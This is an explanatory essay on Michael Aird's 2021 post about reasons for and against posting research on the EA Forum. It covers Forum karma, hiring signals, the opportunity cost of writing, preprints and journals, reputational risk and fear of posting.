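# Michael Aird on reasons for and against posting research on the EA Forum

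## What does Michael Aird's post argue, and whom does it advise?

*Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum* is a blog post that the researcher Michael Aird published on 23 May 2021. He lists six possible reasons to write for the EA Forum and six possible reasons not to, and leaves readers to weigh them for their own case. He begins by saying that many people should write for the Forum more, and that "Maybe you should start posting?" is one of the things he most often tells people who ask him for career advice.

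Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then to act on them. The EA Forum is its main public discussion site. According to the site's wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*, it opened in 2014 with material from an older group blog, and moved to new software with a dedicated team in 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports it. The Forum does not select posts the way a journal selects papers. A moderator checks each newcomer's first post for spam and clear breaches of the norms, and later posts go up automatically, according to the site's April 2022 guide, *You should write on the EA Forum*.

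How prominently the site then shows a post depends partly on karma, the score a post or comment receives from readers' votes. The Forum user AGB pointed out in a comment that each vote was worth one point until late 2018, when the site gave some users double voting power and introduced "strong" upvotes. Karma therefore doesn't show how many people voted. The site also has linkposts, which point to, summarise or reproduce work that first appeared elsewhere, and quick takes, called "shortform" in 2021, which are brief, informal entries that readers hold to a lower standard than full posts.

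### Who Aird was, and where the post came from

In December 2020 Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation, introduced Aird as an Associate Researcher. He had a background in psychology and teaching, and had done research for two smaller EA organisations, Convergence Analysis and the Center on Long-Term Risk. A later Forum profile also lists him, without dates, as a Research Scholar at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He may have held both jobs at once, since in May 2021 he wrote that the post did not necessarily represent the views of his "employers". He is now AI Program Director at Longview Philanthropy where, according to Longview's staff page *Michael Aird*, he leads the AI grantmaking.

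When Aird wrote the post, he was still fairly new to research, and he had used the EA Forum heavily but had comparatively little experience of other venues. In *Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline*, published twelve days earlier, he said he had done about six full-time months of academic research, which had produced one paper, and had spent about eleven months at EA organisations. He warned there that this probably skewed his suggestions towards non-academic research and research for EA audiences. He thought he might have published more posts on the Forum in 2020, excluding linkposts, than anyone else. The forecasting platform Metaculus recorded a final count of 1,625 posts for that year in *How many posts will there be on the Effective Altruism Forum* (2020).

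The post grew out of career calls Aird had held by March 2021, mostly around EA conferences, with more than 30 people who wanted to try research, write for the Forum or learn about some part of the movement's work. He collected the links and notes he thought such people needed in a Google Doc, and many of them told him it was useful. On 27 March he published it as *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum*, a companion post that is mostly a reading list.

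Its section on writing begins with two talks by Aaron Gertler, who worked at CEA. The first, *Why you (yes, you) should post on the EA Forum*, went up on the Forum in June 2020. It argues that the Forum is the best place to put a message before the EA community and that the listener very likely has a message worth sharing. The accompanying handout, *Why you (yes, you) should write for the EA Forum*, offers free editing and has prompts for people who think they have nothing to say (what do you know more about than almost anyone? what have you learned in your career that people in EA should know?). Gertler later commented on a draft of Aird's post. He had already made the case for posting, and Aird mainly added a list of things that might reasonably stop someone from doing it.

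Aird's second motive concerned staffing. He says that many of his reasons bear on the EA movement's ability to make use of willing people, which was also the subject of a series he was publishing that month. The puzzle in that series was that EA had people who wanted to do research, open questions and funders ready to pay, yet matching them was slow and wasted a lot of effort. As an example, he said that Rethink Priorities, where he worked, had recently received about 665 applications for about 10 summer internships, and had turned away some candidates it would confidently have hired with more money and more managers. Any of those applicants could write for the Forum without waiting for an organisation to select them.

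### The twelve reasons and what their order means

In Aird's order, posting could help a person to:

1. test their fit, that is, try a kind of work on a small scale to learn whether they are good at it and like it. The work might be research or writing in general, writing for EA readers, or a particular topic;
2. improve their knowledge, skills and "models", by which he means worked-out views on questions where reasonable people still disagree;
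3. help other people improve the world, through what the posts themselves contain;
4. send a credible signal of their abilities and interests, meaning evidence that would be hard to produce without having them;
5. build a network;
6. gain enjoyment or satisfaction.

Against these he sets the possibilities that posting could:

1. carry a substantial opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same time and energy;
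2. fail to improve other people's knowledge, models, skills and priorities, or make them worse;
3. create an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it;
4. harm the writer's reputation or make it harder to build a network;
5. lead to unpleasant experiences afterwards;
6. be something the writer feels fear, anxiety or aversion about.

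Aird notes that many of his reasons against posting are the reverse of his reasons for it. A post might inform or mislead readers, raise or lower the writer's standing, and be a pleasant or unpleasant experience. He also drafted a counterpart to the first two benefits, which was that posting could mislead people about their own fit and leave them knowing less. He thought this would probably be silly to worry about, so he moved it to a comment under the post with a few other minor considerations. Opportunity cost, information hazards and fear are the only objections without a counterpart among the benefits.

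Aird lists the reasons in roughly descending order of how much he thinks they *should* influence people's decisions in a typical case, not how often they actually do. He assigns no weights and does not rank the benefits against the drawbacks, so readers can't decide whether to post by counting the reasons on each side. A single serious information hazard could be enough to decide against posting, however many benefits applied. He adds that the weight of each reason varies a good deal between people and situations, and suggests talking the decision over with someone "who doesn't live in your brain".

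Five of the six reasons in the first list directly benefit the writer, and helping other people comes third, which is surprising for a movement about helping others. The Forum's guide, written a year later, lists much the same benefits but begins with the direct good a post can do. Aird doesn't explain his order, but one plausible reason is that a beginner's post will usually have a small effect on its readers, whereas learning early whether one is suited to research can affect many years of work.

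Of the reasons against posting, fear has the widest gap between how much it should influence people and how much it does. Aird lists it last, but writes that it seems to be one of the most common and strongest influences on people. If he is right about both, many people are staying silent for the reason that deserves the least weight. He recommends reducing the fear or pushing through it. He lists opportunity cost first and calls it the most common reason for its being a *good idea* not to post, which is a claim about sound decisions rather than about what holds people back.

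Aird italicized statements that are closer to guesswork or that rest on his own experience, including his sentence about how common fear is. He gives no count to support it. He probably drew on his career calls, but people who seek a stranger's advice on getting into research may well be more hesitant than the average member of the community, or less so.

In a footnote, Aird also sorts the reasons against posting into four groups: opportunity cost, reasons why a post may have little value, reasons why it may have negative value, and reasons that are more like personal preferences or "unwarranted (yet understandable) worries". He doesn't say which group each of the six reasons on his main list belongs to. Fear presumably belongs in the last group. The second reason has to be split between two groups because it covers both useless and damaging posts. The footnote's grouping is arguably better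 here, since a useless post takes up some hours of its author's time and a few minutes of its readers', while a damaging one can leave readers worse off than if it had never appeared and calls for a different kind of care.

### Which decisions the post covers

Aird considers both whether to write something specifically for the Forum and whether to adapt or cross-post something that already exists or will exist anyway, such as a thesis, a paper or a personal blog entry. Either could take the form of a full post, a question or a quick take, and he thinks somewhat similar points apply to commenting. Writing for the Forum and reusing other work are worth considering separately because they require very different amounts of effort, since someone with a finished university essay, for example, has already done most of the work.

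Aird leaves out advice on how to write, pick topics and get feedback, much of which the companion post covers through its links. He also doesn't focus on other venues, such as academic journals, preprint servers, news media, blogging platforms and LessWrong (a neighbouring discussion site). He focuses on the Forum because he thinks some people should sometimes focus on it, and because he knows more about it than about the alternatives. He expects modified versions of many of his points to apply to other venues, and says many people should write for those venues instead or as well.

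Aird also doesn't explicitly compare posting with any other specific action. This limits the post's usefulness, because opportunity cost is first on his list of objections. Whether twenty hours on a Forum post is time well spent depends on what else those hours could have gone to, such as a journal submission or job applications, and readers have to work that out for themselves.

Aird described the companion post as most relevant to people interested in research roles, in jobs at explicitly EA organisations, or in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The May post suits much the same people, since he presumes that Forum posts work as signals mainly to employers and funders close to the movement, and mainly for research. He also expects his readers to be cautious. When he discusses the worry that a post might be useless or misleading, he says that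 anyone reading that sentence is probably the type to worry too much. That may be true of most people who look up reasons for and against posting before they post, but it doesn't help overconfident writers, who are less likely to read the list.

Aird opens by conceding that not everyone should post, though he specifies in a footnote that this is obviously true of the world's population but only *probably* true of the EA community. He finds it plausible that everyone in the community could usefully post something at some point, perhaps one quick take or an adapted university essay, and that this would be both net positive and worth the opportunity cost. The second condition is harder to meet, since the post must be more valuable than whatever else the person would have done with the time, but his examples are small enough to make it believable. He adds that the Forum's staff could change the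 site's features or moderation if everyone did start posting.

### Reception, and Aird's later advice

The post did not draw much attention. It has 32 karma and ten comments, most of them by Aird himself, while the companion post has 98 karma. A score of 32 was unremarkable for Aird, whose other posts from that May range from 22 to 70, and it is higher than the 21 for the linkpost to Gertler's first talk. The post may have reached more people than its karma suggests, because the Forum's 2022 guide links to it for readers who want a longer discussion of the upsides and downsides.

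In June 2022 Aird published *Interested in EA/longtermist research careers?*, a prioritised list of resources that has 112 karma. By then he estimated that he had given career advice to more than 200 people in the community since 2020. In a note at the top of the companion post, he now recommends this list ahead of that post. The list includes the companion post, but he suggests trying all of the resources above it first.

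Writing for the Forum has a small place in the newer list. The first section covers things to apply for, including jobs, training programmes, internships and funding. Posting appears in the last main section, which Aird describes as mostly about how to use any time left after applying. He says it is "sometimes worth" doing independent research and sharing it for feedback, for example on the Forum. But he warns that entirely independent research is often bad for people's happiness, productivity and speed of learning, and may often be best treated "only as a backup plan". The May 2021 post is not among the links.

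This is not quite a reversal, because the warning is about working alone, without a mentor or regular feedback, and someone who has both can still post to the Forum. The two pieces also answer different questions. A ranked list of career resources has to put posting behind better options, while the 2021 post considers only whether to post at all. But one change does affect the original argument. In 2021, the first reason Aird gave for posting was to test one's fit. A year later, he wrote that people who can get a job or training place will probably find it much better for that purpose than anything they would have done independently.

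## What can a researcher gain by posting?

Someone who can't yet get a research job can still find out whether research suits them by doing some and writing it up. In *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum*, Aird says writers can judge their fit by noticing how the work goes, sending a draft to people they choose, reading the comments after publication, or asking for reactions through an anonymous form or a reader survey. He gives the same list for his second benefit, learning. Much of this doesn't require publishing, so a person could test their fit and learn a good deal by sharing a document with only a few people.

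### Writing, drafts and comments

Aird's example of learning by writing is his post on whether to work and donate now or later. He thinks nobody can yet answer some of the crucial questions on this topic with much confidence. But writing the post gave him tentative opinions that have since informed some of his career and donation decisions, more likely for the better than for the worse. A private essay could have done the same if he had finished it. In late 2020 he said that writing for the Forum and LessWrong had pushed him to build the skills and knowledge he needed, so an audience may help mainly by motivating the author to finish.

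Aird learned less from comments on his published posts than he might have guessed, but a lot from writing the posts and from surveying his readers. He also thinks that early on he should more often have asked people who knew more about his topics to review his drafts. He doesn't explain why he values the two kinds of feedback differently. One likely reason is that a writer can choose reviewers for what they know and can still change the argument in response, while comments come from whoever happens to read the post and has time to reply. But in *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025), Sarah Cheng, who led the Forum's team at CEA, quoted a user who had learned to write thoughtfully and empathetically largely through the comments, and doubted they would have learned it otherwise.

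In February 2025 the Forum user meugen made a stronger case for holding back. In meugen's view, an idea develops first through one person thinking alone, then in a small community, then in public. The Forum is the small community, and it can't replace thinking alone, because even well-meant comments can amplify a writer's biases or lead them in the wrong direction. The post also argues that most writers know people smarter than the average Forum reader, so talking to one of them may be more informative than a comment thread.

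The claim about early ideas is hard to test, and meugen gives no example of an idea that comments spoiled. Whether a writer has access to better critics depends on who they know. Someone at a research organisation probably does, but probably not another user Cheng quoted, who had no EA group nearby and relied on the Forum as their main contact with the movement. The average reader is also the wrong comparison, since most readers don't comment, and those who do may know the subject better than the rest.

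Votes are also feedback, but arguably a worse kind, and karma may measure something other than a writer's fit for research. A commenter under Aird's post had the impression that the Forum rewards confidence over nuance, familiar subjects over new ones, and a certain sort of criticism and "drama", while discouraging very technical work. The commenter admitted that this was subjective, and Aird pointed out that the Forum's incentives might still be better than whatever would otherwise influence the writer. Cheng, who had seen the site's data, came to a similar view. After leaving the team in 2026, she wrote that drama drove the most engagement and led to the worst comment sections.

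Even if private review gives the writer better criticism, other people don't benefit from it. In 2026 a Forum user asked Toby Tremlett, who had taken over the site from Cheng, whether he had talked to key decision-makers about writing more on the Forum instead of discussing things in Google Docs. Tremlett said he had, and that nudging organisations had led to some great posts, but he lacked the time to do much more of it. The organisers of the *AI Blogging Fellowship* (2025) had the same worry about in-person conversations at AI hubs, which they thought were often deeper than anything online. They looked for 15 people who knew the subject to write three blog posts each in six weeks.

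An author can do both by sending a draft to two or three experts and then publishing what holds up to their criticism. Aird wishes he had asked more experts, but he doesn't regret publishing.

### What readers get

Aird thinks people overestimate how hard it is to write something useful. In 2021 the EA movement was small and new, and its members were fairly young on average, so there were many simple jobs that nobody had done. Someone could summarise a body of knowledge for EA readers, explain professional researchers' work to a wider audience, build a database that "obviously" should exist, or write down a point that several people had thought of but none had published. He says anyone could have made some of his more useful pieces.

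In 2020, Michael Aird ran an anonymous survey of people who had read anything of his on the Forum or LessWrong, to find out how useful his writing was. He explained that abstract research gives its author little clear feedback, and that the reactions he did get were probably too positive because they often came from people who had chosen to contact him under their own names. He later summarised the first 21 responses.

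Nine of the 21 respondents answered the question about changed beliefs, mostly describing fairly small shifts. They named collections and summaries, such as a directory of open research questions and a database of estimates of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe). Someone also named comments Aird had left on another person's Google Doc, which is a small point in favour of draft review. Five answered the question about changed decisions or plans. One said Aird's writing had contributed meaningfully to a piece of work that Aird considered quite valuable. Another said his list of history topics had influenced them somewhat, and a third said one of his posts might inform an important decision. There was also one other small influence.

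Fifteen people filled in a box, mostly with complaints that the topics didn't interest them, that they already knew the material, or that the posts were long or rambling or lacked a summary. Some said they were too busy or blamed their own attention span. Ten left general feedback, including encouragement, requests that Aird be more concise, and some remarks that his original research wasn't very impressive.

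Aird concluded from this that his summaries and collections had been worth making. He also became a little more confident about pursuing a research career instead of, for example, operations or the civil service. He warned against reading much into the data, since only 21 people had answered, they had selected themselves and might like his work more than most readers did, and they might have wanted to spare his feelings. The last two problems would inflate the results, so his effect on readers as a whole was probably even smaller.

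A commenter pointed out that original research usually has a narrower target audience, so a survey of general readers will undervalue it. This may explain the preference for summaries. Aird partly accepted this, but thought readers outside the target audience would be more likely to say nothing, or to say the work wasn't relevant to them, than to call it unimpressive. The result also slightly confused him, because his original research and ideas seemed to have helped his job and grant applications, while he had no sign that the summaries had.

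### Does posting help anyone get hired?

Aird argues that a Forum post can be a credible signal because it may show knowledge and styles of reasoning and communication that EA employers particularly value. Without that advantage, a university assignment would often do about as well. He also hoped that posts might save everyone time by replacing work tests, the sample tasks that employers set for applicants. A post had replaced a work test for him once in about 20 applications to EA organisations, although he had often supplied posts as writing samples.

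People who had read Aird's posts were involved in several selection processes in which he was invited to apply, came fairly close to an offer, or received one. Some of these were hiring rounds closed to the public. He is cautious about crediting the posts, because the readers might have learned about his work anyway, he would have applied to the public rounds without an invitation, and he thinks the hirers relied more on work tests than on posts.

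He had given fuller figures in late 2020, in a Q&A with Rethink Priorities staff. In 2019 he applied for about 30 roles and received two offers. In 2020, when he was posting heavily, he applied for about 11 and received four offers. (The totals don't match the later figure of about 20, which may count only EA organisations.) His success rate rose a lot, but by 2020 he also had an EA research job on his CV and, having left full-time teaching, far more time to build relevant skills. He got his first research offer before writing anything for the Forum. The employer's work test was essentially to write a Forum post on a set topic, and his answer became one of his first posts.

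In the same session Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, said that writing a thoughtful and engaging Forum post was one of the best ways for a would-be researcher to stand out, and that he had seen many great hires do it. His testimony is valuable because he was doing the hiring, but it doesn't show whether the posts got them hired. In the thread *At Rethink Priorities, we don't take people's EA Forum user history*, people from the same organisation explain that test tasks largely decide its standard hiring rounds. A good post might lead someone there to invite its author to apply, but the invitation gives no advantage afterwards. A post could count directly only when the organisation asked for writing samples, as it had in the past.

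One of them adds that people who have written very good things on the Forum usually do very well on the tests anyway. If so, Wildeford's great hires may have stood out on the Forum because they were good at research, and would have passed the test without posting. A post could still get someone invited to apply, which matters most for people who wouldn't otherwise have applied.

The recruiters in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (2025), held on the Forum that July, also relied heavily on work tests. Evan Vandermeer of the funder Open Philanthropy said that many organisations run closed hiring rounds for people they already know of. To become known, he suggested volunteering, attending EA conferences, joining relevant communities and submitting thoughtful applications. He didn't mention posting, though it could perhaps count as joining a community. Calum Richards of GiveWell, which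 evaluates charities, said that it fills a substantial majority of its roles through applications.

Employers seem to give more weight to personal contact than to published work. Michelle Hutchinson (2025), who has more than ten years of hiring experience in the movement, writes in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* that she typically learns most from watching someone attempt a task close to the real job. She also values informal references from people who have worked with both her and the applicant. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* says that AI safety employers similarly learn more from working directly with someone, or from a trusted colleague's endorsement, than from interviews or even publications.

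This makes Aird's fifth benefit, building a network, look more useful than the fourth. Sending a draft to a relevant person introduces the writer to them, and replying to comments can start a conversation that continues at a conference. Aird is also surer of this benefit. He says posting "definitely" helped him build a network and led people to ask for his input, but only that it "may have" improved his career. Cheng quotes a Forum user who shared a post, heard from a reader who encouraged them to apply for a role, and got the job. She chose such quotes to illustrate the site's value, so they don't show how often this happens.

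### Can a post still signal ability when AI can draft it?

Aird wrote before ChatGPT existed, when a clear and well-organised post was reasonable evidence that its author could write one. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to a similar signal on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small coding jobs with a short written proposal. In their model, tailoring a proposal to the job is easier for able workers, so they do more of it and employers can use it to judge ability. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. They also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information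 about ability, and found that employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after it introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. Employers gave more weight to workers' records instead, and the correlation between the platform's reputation score and hearing back rose by 22%. The economists note that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

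A Forum post probably keeps more of its value as a signal than a cover letter does, because it's longer and its author may have to defend it in the comments. But a hirer can no longer assume that the person named on a post did the writing, or the thinking. An author with a good record from before AI writing tools existed has an advantage that a beginner can't acquire now.

Research fellowships still ask for writing, though often it is written for the application. The application to MATS, an AI safety research programme, began with a CV, two medium-length essays and references, according to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, another applicant, yeedrag (2025), describes a coding test followed by interviews or work tests, one of which was to write a research proposal. GovAI looks for people who can produce clearly written,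 insightful research, or who show signs of learning to (*Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*). Practice on the Forum could help with any of these, even if the selectors never see a post.

Public writing may also matter more now. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Tom MacWright, who complains that he knows nothing about job applicants whose text, portfolios and code are AI-written: "They haven't put themselves out there." Years of posts and arguments in an applicant's own voice would answer that complaint, but many people don't have the time to write them. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) raises this objection. It accepts public writing as a reasonable signal of commitment but warns that the field may be selecting for people whose circumstances allow long periods of uncertainty.

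### Enjoyment, and how many people are reading

Enjoyment comes last on Aird's list. Writing can be stimulating and a finished post satisfying, and upvotes, interesting replies or a kind word at a conference can add to that. He has found posting more enjoyable than unpleasant, even leaving aside the career benefits. He says he was at times moderately "addicted" to the Forum, though he thinks this was mostly neutral or slightly good for him, since it replaced things like video games and stand-up comedy. A user commenting on Cheng's January 2025 post, however, complained that the site's serious tone created pressure "to act like a robot".

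Most of these benefits depend on having readers, and the Forum's monthly users fell by 35%, from a peak of 5,509 in November 2022 to 3,561 two years later. The peak was unusual because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, collapsed that month and prompted a lot of discussion. In January 2025 Cheng noted that usage was still higher than in early 2022, so a post may reach at least as many people now as when Aird gave his advice. One user cited a 42% fall in applications to the movement's main conferences between 2022 and 2024 to argue that the Forum's decline came from the wider movement and not from the site. Cheng thought the explanation was more complicated, partly because the events team had chosen to spend less.

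These figures leave out many readers. In *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey*, Sarah Cheng (2024) reported 13,700 logged-in users over the year to September 2023. About half the traffic came from people who weren't logged in, so she estimated a total of 20,000 to 30,000 users. Many of the survey's 609 respondents treated the Forum as entertainment, often in place of social media.

Usage stopped falling in 2025. Cheng described it as pretty stable in *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025), and a commenter there put total engagement at around 240 hours a day. For about 3,500 monthly users, that would be about two hours each per month across all the site's posts and comments.

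CEA cut the Forum's staff over the same period, from about five full-time posts to 3.5 in January 2025, 2.5 that June, and a little over 1.5 in 2026. In January 2025, Cheng guessed, with low confidence, that the team was already too small to sustain the site's value. Usage held up anyway, though it is a weak measure of the quality of the discussion. New writers probably get less help than when Gertler offered free editing in 2020, although Tremlett still sometimes offers light editing. But new writers may also find it easier to get noticed. Cheng believed that the small number of people who post very actively have an outsized influence on the movement, and that even one thoughtful comment a week would be a significant contribution.

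## What does posting cost the writer, and when is formal publication a better use of the time?

The biggest drawback of posting is usually the time it takes, and opportunity cost is first on Aird's list of reasons not to post in *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum*. He adds that people can often share something quickly, but that spending less time usually means getting fewer of the benefits.

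Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student has a finished thesis chapter that would take 4 hours to adapt for the Forum and an idea for a new post that would take 40. Counting the benefits to both the student and the readers, the adapted chapter is worth 10 points and the new post 60. Whether either is a good use of time depends on how many points per hour the student's best alternative would produce.

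| Best other use of the time | Points per hour | Net value of adapting the chapter | Net value of the new post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | 0.5 | +8 | +40 |
| Applying for jobs | 2 | +2 | −20 |
| Finishing a journal article | 3 | −2 | −60 |

Adapting the chapter is worthwhile if an hour spent elsewhere yields less than 2.5 points, and writing the new post is worthwhile if it yields less than 1.5. So a student who would otherwise play video games should do both, one with jobs to apply for should only adapt the chapter, and one with an article to finish should do neither for now.

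In practice, some hours are harder to spare than the example assumes. Four hours may come out of a quiet Sunday, but forty will probably displace something more important, so a writer can give up more for each hour spent on a long post than on a short one. The example also groups all the benefits together. Someone who adapts an old chapter gives readers something useful and gets a writing sample, but learns little about whether they enjoy research, which is the benefit Aird puts first. To find that out, they have to write something new, though it needn't take forty hours.

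Small tasks can also take longer than expected. One first-time poster spent 30 to 60 minutes struggling with bold text and headings, and another ten minutes working out what the linkpost option was for.

### Linkposting

The easiest way to put existing work on the Forum is a linkpost, which can be just a link and a short summary. Some time before the May 2021 post, Aird asked on the Forum whether people should linkpost nearly everything relevant to EA. He suggested linkposting a piece if it was much more relevant to EA than average, someone in the movement had written it, it seemed good or otherwise interesting, and the author probably wouldn't mind. Other work might qualify if there was a good reason. He thought it would be silly to include every academic article on animal consciousness, or people's blog posts about their gardens. He also tried a low-effort version himself by posting the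 flashcards he had made while reading Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*.

Aaron Gertler replied that the Forum's team wanted almost all well-written EA content to eventually be on the site, either in full or as a linkpost with a summary. He didn't much mind whether the author belonged to the movement. He preferred one linkpost with a few sentences of summary and commentary to three or four bare links. If the site became cluttered, he said, the team should handle it and the people posting weren't at fault.

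That exchange is more than five years old, and the team is probably less able to handle clutter now that CEA has cut its staff. Sarah Cheng wrote in 2026 that she would be happier with a smaller, healthier Forum than a larger one more like the rest of the internet. A linkpost with a good summary is probably still welcome, but Gertler's reply no longer shows that the team wants everything.

### Preprints and peer review

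Someone who publishes a paper can still linkpost it, so the harder decision is whether to write the paper. The comparison below is not Aird's. Most of it comes from AI safety researchers, who usually post on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, so some of it may not apply to the EA Forum.

For someone who wants a university career, academic credit may be the deciding factor. One academic commented on the Forum that writing posts takes time from grant applications, journal papers and books, all of which count towards tenure and promotion. They said a 9,000-word Forum post counts for "absolutely nothing", while the same text in a peer-reviewed journal would count for a lot. They suggested that authors label posts as rough drafts of planned articles and ask for feedback on that basis. They also wanted EA journals whose editors would look for popular posts and invite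 the writers to revise them for publication.

Posting on a forum is much faster than formal publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. That delay matters a lot for a finding about the newest AI models, but much less for a literature summary or a philosophical argument.

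Whether peer review provides better scrutiny depends on the reviewers. *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026), written by researchers planning a new journal, describes reviewers at machine learning conferences as rushed and weakly motivated. Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly delegate their reviews to ChatGPT. The journal's planners also criticize forums and preprints, where they say that often only the most popular work gets deep expert review. They had a journal to promote, but their criticism of forums is believable because commenters choose what to read, and mostly choose what other people are already discussing. A conference at least assigns reviewers to an unknown author's paper, even if they read it in a hurry.

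One researcher who regularly writes for both forums and peer-reviewed venues says that reviewed work forces them to think more clearly. They worry that people who write only for forums never learn to write papers and so can't move to academic outlets later. They recommend starting with a preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review, often on the arXiv server.

A commenter on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post in favour of more formal publication, doubted that nearly everyone who doesn't write papers is making a mistake. For some people, writing papers would take too much time from other work. The commenter also rejected the idea that academics don't read blog posts, since many peer-reviewed machine learning papers come with one. Readers may not wait for the formal version either. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually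 seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. That applies to big papers, though, and a beginner's preprint may get no more attention than a beginner's post.

Preprints have also become harder for newcomers to publish. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, where previously an email address from a reputable institution was enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and AI tools are helping to drive the increase. Since 1 October each author may submit only two papers a month, though few beginners write that fast. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, points out that rejected papers count towards it. Authors who submit unchecked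 AI output also risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026).

arXiv may reject much of what Aird encourages people to post. Its moderators can decline course projects, research proposals and anything without substantive research, and Avasthi says that review articles now have to pass peer review first. A student with a good university essay or a useful summary of other people's work probably has to post it on a forum or a personal blog.

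The academic's wish for a journal has partly come true for research on AI alignment, which is about getting AI systems to do what people intend. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that their journal was open for submissions. It publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. It also pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reports, and plans to make most payments between $500 and $2,000 per review. It isn't yet clear that paying reviewers makes review quick, and four of the papers the journal's website lists as under review still need more reviewers. The Unjournal, a nonprofit founded in 2023, separates expert review from publication. It commissions public evaluations of research from universities and EA organisations, and has completed more than 55 sets of them. It's useful for substantial research, but a beginner can't count on being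 chosen.

Writing a paper makes the most sense when the research is already done. The planners of the alignment journal estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries. A few more weeks of writing and answering reviewers adds little to that, and it earns credit that universities recognise and makes people outside the author's circle more likely to trust the result. But someone who has no results yet and wants to work at an EA organisation would have to spend months on a paper before finding out whether anyone cares about the question. They would usually do better to write a short post first and turn it into a paper only if knowledgeable readers think it's worth the effort.

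### Reputation

Aird thinks the risk to a writer's reputation deserves "at least a little bit of consideration" from people who might want jobs at EA organisations and who tend to write a lot of quick posts. He includes himself in this group. He has seen some signs that posting harmed him slightly, though he doesn't say what they were, and he still thinks it more likely helped his career than hurt it. Since he posted far more than most people, his experience should somewhat reassure anyone considering a first post. But it is limited evidence, because Aird did get hired, and a candidate whose posts had put an employer off would probably never find out.

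He also points out that a worse reputation can be accurate. If someone's posts show that they are poorly suited to research, an employer who notices may spare them a painful job that would have slowed their career. But in a comment he guesses that posts rarely decide a rejection, and that when they do, the employer has often made a mistake, such as treating a quick year-old idea as strong evidence of the writer's current ability. Labelling a rough idea as rough, or posting it as a quick take, should make that mistake less likely.

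A post can also help a writer with one audience and hurt them with another. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people are very confident and know very little. Academics who think this may not distinguish much between LessWrong and the EA Forum. Someone applying to both universities and EA organisations might want to show them different work.

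### Unpleasant experiences and fear

Aird says little about unpleasant experiences, except that they could make people less involved in EA or more likely to leave. Other Forum users have been more specific. One collected stories from acquaintances and Twitter about why people with something to say hadn't posted it, and readers added their own in the comments.

Someone in finance wanted to argue that EA could influence the ethical criteria that guide trillions of dollars of investment. After talking to friends, they felt they "had to write a whole scientific thesis just to not be torn apart". Another person was afraid of putting in a lot of work and being ignored. A commenter who regularly writes for about 1.3 million people finds the Forum much more intimidating, because criticism is more likely there. Another often feels embarrassed after posting, however readers respond. One person whose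 first post got 20 karma doubted they would have tried again if it had got 3.

These stories support Aird's guess that fear is common, but they can't show how common, because the person who collected them just asked around. The readers who replied were willing to write a comment, so the most frightened people are probably missing. Other things also stopped people from writing. A grantmaker who worried that very large projects would draw people away from more cost-effective small ones had never found the time to write about it. An expert on nuclear fusion knew which parts of the industry philanthropy could help, but had apparently never thought of writing it down.

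Some fear may be useful. One confident writer commented that without it they would "inundate the forum with random ramblings". They added that general encouragement makes people like them post too much, while general warnings make hesitant people post too little. They recommended asking friends, who probably know which kind of person the writer is. Aird gives similar advice, which is better than any general rule if the friends are willing to say no.

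The collector's suggestions include talking an idea over repeatedly before writing, starting with a quick take or a question, and publishing a post without looking at it again. A writer who never looks would avoid some bad feelings but also miss the comments. The collector paid someone to help with the post listing these suggestions. They talked through the ideas on a call, the helper wrote a draft, and they edited it together. The collector thought this took much less time than writing it alone.

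### Do votes reward the wrong things?

The commenter who thought the Forum rewards confidence and drama, cole_haus, was making a broader objection that Aird's list doesn't include. In a June 2021 comment on *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum*, cole_haus wrote that posting exposes writers to skewed incentives. Writers avoid this only if the site's mechanics don't influence them or mostly reward what is actually good.

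Aird asked whether the worry was people writing too many posts or bending their beliefs to suit the audience. He thought writing too much was the bigger problem, though not a huge one. cole_haus added that votes can also shift a writer's attention. This may be the hardest effect to notice, since someone can be honest in every post and still spend a year on whatever topics get upvotes.

cole_haus didn't blame readers for this. People like what they already know, and technical work takes time or expertise to judge. A reader who can't check a claim may also find a confident statement more informative than a cautious one. Cheng's later remark that drama drives engagement supports part of cole_haus's impression. Engagement was one of the main things her team measured. She also wrote that she no longer trusted the community to correct itself. Her remark concerns how much people read and comment,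 however, and doesn't show that drama earns more karma or that the site discourages technical posts.

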